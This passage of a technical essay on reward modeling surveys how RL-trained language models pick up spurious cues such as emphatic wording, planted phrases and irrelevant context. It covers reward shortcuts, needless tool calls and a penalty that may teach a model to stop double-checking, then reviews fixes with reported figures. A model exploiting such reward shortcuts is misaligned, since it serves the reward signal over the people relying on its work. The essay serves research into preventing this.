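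A more recent method, CausalRM, does not require the developer to name the bias. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the tag experiment, describe it in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. CausalRM splits the reward model's internal representation of a prompt and answer into two parts. Only the first part feeds into the reward, and a penalty limits how much information it can hold. An extra network learns to predict raters' preferences from the second part, and training changes the representation to make those predictions fail. The two parts together must also be able to reconstruct the original representation, which stops the model from discarding information.

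On Anthropic's dialogue data, CausalRM scored the preferred answer higher 72.3% of the time, against 70.6% for a standard reward model. On two sets of mathematics problems, PPO gave an average accuracy of 74.0% with CausalRM, 67.8% with the standard reward model and 72.5% with the best alternative. CausalRM's average reward hardly varied with the length of an answer, while the other reward models tended to give long answers lower scores.

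Yupei Yang and colleagues also planted a shortcut by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They then tested the reward models on pairs where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Training on the altered data instead of clean data lowered the standard model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7 points.

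The method's design doesn't fully explain this success. The planted phrase predicted preferences in the training data, so the extra network should remove it from the second part. Reconstruction would then favour keeping it in the first part, where it could affect the reward. The limit on information in the first part may have removed it, but the method doesn't guarantee that this limit would remove other shortcuts.

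The phrase was also in the answers, but a cue in the prompt can affect a comparison only by changing how much another feature, such as length, counts. Neither method was tested on this interaction. The two-model method could probably be adapted to it by giving the small model only an answer's length and whether the prompt is emphatic. The small model could then learn the extra preference for length on emphatic prompts, making the main model less likely to learn it.

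### Charging for needless work

If a cue became tied to effort because waste was free, the reward can put a price on waste. Yang and colleagues did this for tool calls. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, acted as a judge. For each call, it saw the question, the type of tool and what the model had sent to it, then decided whether a competent model could have answered correctly without the tool. Each unnecessary call cost 0.5:

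reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls).

A correct answer with one needless search therefore earned 0.5, and a correct answer with three earned −0.5, which is less than a wrong answer with no searches earned. The table compares models trained on the same cues with and without the penalty.

| Cue | Test | Increase in searches, no penalty | Increase in searches, penalty | Accuracy with cue, no penalty | Accuracy with cue, penalty |
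|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | DeepMath | +21.7 | 0.0 | 48.8% | 55.2% |
| Answer tags | GSM8K | +9.5 | +0.3 | 81.6% | 91.8% |
| WEB_INDEX line | DeepMath | +19.9 | 0.0 | 53.4% | 55.2% |
| WEB_INDEX line | GSM8K | +39.2 | 0.0 | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| REFERENCE tag | DeepMath | +7.7 | +0.2 | 56.4% | 58.6% |
| REFERENCE tag | GSM8K | +20.1 | +0.1 | 86.4% | 92.0% |

The penalty nearly eliminated the cue effect, even though the cue still perfectly marked the factual questions during training. Accuracy with the cue rose in all six comparisons. Without the cue, it rose in four and fell in two, including a drop from 93.4% to 89.2% on GSM8K for the answer tags. Each figure comes from a single training run.

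However, these tests include only mathematics problems, which never require a search. A model that had stopped searching altogether would produce the same search figures. Yang and colleagues report no results on factual questions with the penalty, so it is unclear whether the model still searched when it should, which is half of the standard for a good repair.

The judge may also wrongly label a useful search as unnecessary. If it does so with probability *e*, the penalty lowers the reward for that search by 0.5*e* on average. A search that raises the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points therefore still increases the expected reward as long as the judge is wrong less than 60% of the time. For a search that raises the chance by only 5 points, that limit falls to 10%.

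The problem with double-checking comes from the instructions Yang and colleagues gave the judge, which say that using a tool to double-check is not necessary. Every such check therefore lowers the reward by 0.5, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points, which few checks do. The rule makes sense for web searches during arithmetic, but applying it to effort would teach a model to stop checking its work.

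Reducing the penalty may not help, because GRPO can undo the reduction. Suppose four of eight responses include a check that carries a penalty of 0.01, and all eight are correct. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the four responses with a check get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1, just as they would if the penalty were 0.5. Now suppose the check prevents an error that otherwise occurs 5% of the time, which raises the expected reward by much more than the penalty lowers it. In about 81% of such groups, no error occurs and training pushes strongly against the check. In most of the rest, one unchecked response is wrong, and the push in favour of checking is less than half as strong. On balance, GRPO would discourage the check even though it raises the expected reward. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation avoids this.

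A developer who adapts the penalty to emphasis and effort should show the judge the task without the emphatic wording. Otherwise, the judge may apply the same shortcut and decide that more checking is necessary because the prompt says "IMPORTANT!!!".

### Training for the same response with and without the cue

*Consistency training* can remove a learned shortcut after reward training. The developer samples the model's response to a prompt without the cue, then trains the model to give the same response when the cue is added. The model's behaviour on prompts without the cue should change little, because it is trained on its own responses.

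The fine-tuning experiment in *Reasoning Shift* was similar, but it used existing example answers. Rodionov and colleagues wanted to stop irrelevant text from shortening a model's reasoning. They took 10% of the supervised fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 and left about a quarter of those examples unchanged. They added up to 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare or of unrelated conversation to the prompts of the rest. They then fine-tuned the Olmo checkpoint from just after supervised fine-tuning on this mixture and tested it on MATH-500.

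| Text before the problem | Reasoning tokens, original | Reasoning tokens, fine-tuned | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,671 | 2,869 | 94.5% | 96.1% |
| Conversation, 16,000 tokens | 1,781 | 2,674 | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| Conversation, 32,000 tokens | 1,611 | 2,606 | 89.1% | 89.8% |
| Shakespeare, 32,000 tokens | 1,908 | 2,806 | 91.4% | 93.8% |

The irrelevant text had shortened the original model's reasoning by 29% to 40%. After fine-tuning, it shortened reasoning by only 2% to 9%, even when the text was twice as long as any in the training data. But the loss of accuracy hardly changed: with 32,000 tokens of conversation, it was 5.4 points before fine-tuning and 6.3 points after. Measuring only the length of the reasoning would therefore have overstated how well fine-tuning worked.

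Fine-tuning also raised accuracy when there was no irrelevant text. Since the comparison is with the model before any extra training, some of the improvement may come from seeing more examples.

For emphasis, the developer must also choose whether to train on the model's response to the plain prompt or the emphatic one. If the model wastes effort on emphatic prompts, the plain response is the right target for both. But if it has learned to produce better work only when a prompt is emphatic, training on the plain response would reinforce the poorer work. The developer can decide task by task, using the shorter response when both are correct and the correct one when only one is. The training data should also include requests for effort and real statements of stakes, paired with responses that take them into account. Otherwise, the model might learn to ignore anything that comes before a task.

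### Effort settings

People may write "IMPORTANT!!!" because they have no better way to ask for more work. An explicit effort setting gives them one. In *e1*, Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow such a setting by adding a sentence such as "Let's spend 40% effort" to each question. They chose the percentage at random between 20% and 100%, so it was unrelated to the question's difficulty.

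The reward depended on that percentage. For each question, they sampled 16 responses and calculated the average length of the correct ones. A correct answer earned 1 if it was shorter than

r × 2.5 × (average length of the correct responses),

where r is the requested effort as a fraction, and 0 otherwise. If correct responses averaged 1,000 tokens, the limit was 2,500 tokens at 100% effort, 1,000 at 40% and 500 at 20%. Because the limit depends on the question, hard problems get more room than easy ones without anyone having to rate their difficulty.

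At the start of training, the sentence made almost no difference to response length. After 1,000 steps, requesting more effort led to longer reasoning and, overall, higher accuracy. Before training, the models had needed 1.9 to 3.7 times as many tokens to reach the same accuracy in mathematics. In a separate experiment with a small model, the easier half of the problems took about 20% of the tokens at full effort, so the model still adjusted to difficulty.

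This result also bears on how cue effects arise, because it shows that GRPO can tie a phrase in the prompt to the length of reasoning even when the two are almost unlinked at the start. The models were trained only on mathematics, yet the phrase also changed how much they wrote on law school admission questions and other subjects. But the reward depended directly on the phrase, and the phrase was an effort request, so the experiment does not show that a phrase with no effect on the reward would become linked to effort in the same way.

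A setting like this might not remove an existing cue effect. Kleinman and colleagues calculate the length limit from the model's own responses to each prompt. If a model averages 1,000 tokens on a plain prompt and 1,400 on the emphatic version, then at 40% effort the limits are 1,000 and 1,400. Training could shorten the responses to both prompts and still leave those to the emphatic version 40% longer. Using the plain prompt's average as the limit for both versions would fix this.

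Some current models use a penalty that changes with the setting. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an effort value that users can set, with a charge for each reasoning token that is higher at low effort. To see how this interacts with wording, suppose the value of one more token falls exponentially as reasoning gets longer, as A·e^(−ℓ/s), and the charge falls exponentially with the effort value b, as k₀·e^(−b/τ). The model does best to stop when the two are equal, at a length of

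ℓ = s·ln(A/k₀) + (s/τ)·b.

Raising the effort value lengthens reasoning at a steady rate, matching the approximate trend *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* derives. But if emphasis leads the model to treat extra reasoning as twice as valuable, A doubles and reasoning grows by s·ln 2 tokens at every setting. In this simplified model, the effects of wording and the setting add together, so neither cancels the other. The company also caps the total penalty, so tokens beyond the cap add no further penalty.

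Tests of released models show that asking for effort still has an effect when the effort setting stays fixed. In Raindrop's small test, an instruction to think hard had about as much effect as raising the setting. Weinberger and Hozez found that asking Claude Sonnet 5 for several approaches multiplied its output by about 2.5 in Claude Code and 2.7 in a simpler agent program. Asking for certainty multiplied it by 4.1 in Claude Code, though the interval was wide, from 1.4 to 8.6. Asking for deep thinking multiplied it by only 1.25 to 1.3, perhaps because Sonnet 5 already adjusts its own reasoning. For seven open models, the effort setting available through one provider did not reliably change how much they wrote. Pure emphasis may have less influence than these requests, but having an effort setting is no reason to assume that emphasis has none.

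### Prompt fixes

The simplest way to reduce wasted effort is to tell the model to do less. Weinberger and Hozez tested an instruction that defined the scope of the task, asked for the smallest sufficient change and said when to stop. On clearly specified programming tasks, it did not lower the success rate. It had little effect on how much most models reasoned, but it halved GLM-5.2's reasoning. Five wordings of the instruction, tested on three models, reduced reasoning by 7% to 15%.

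On a task with an ambiguous specification, Claude Sonnet 5 failed 3 of 5 runs with the instruction to stop early and none of 5 without it. The failed solutions passed the visible tests but not the hidden ones, because the agent had not read a project file containing the requirements. This is weak evidence on its own, since a difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in six. The unread file strengthens it, because an instruction to stop early could lead the agent to skip that file. Weinberger and Hozez recommend telling the agent to inspect the project's files whenever the specification is incomplete.

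Even a successful prompt fix only masks a learned link. In the toy model, an instruction to do less lowers the general tendency b but does not change w_c, the strength of the link. The gap between emphatic and plain prompts shrinks from 23 points to 7, the reverse of the amplification in the earlier example, but returns to 23 when the instruction is removed. OpenAI's instruction to Codex about goblins was a similar temporary fix.

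Requests for more work show the same pattern. When Rodionov and colleagues added irrelevant text to the input, gpt-oss-120b wrote 14% more reasoning with DeepSeek's maximum-effort prompt than with the standard prompt. The irrelevant text cut its reasoning by 51% under both prompts. With that text present, the maximum-effort prompt raised accuracy by 2.7 points for Qwen and 3.9 for Gemma but lowered it by 2.2 for gpt-oss. The request changed how much the models wrote overall without making them less sensitive to the irrelevant text. A developer who relies on a prompt fix therefore has to repeat the paired tests whenever the system prompt or the agent software changes.
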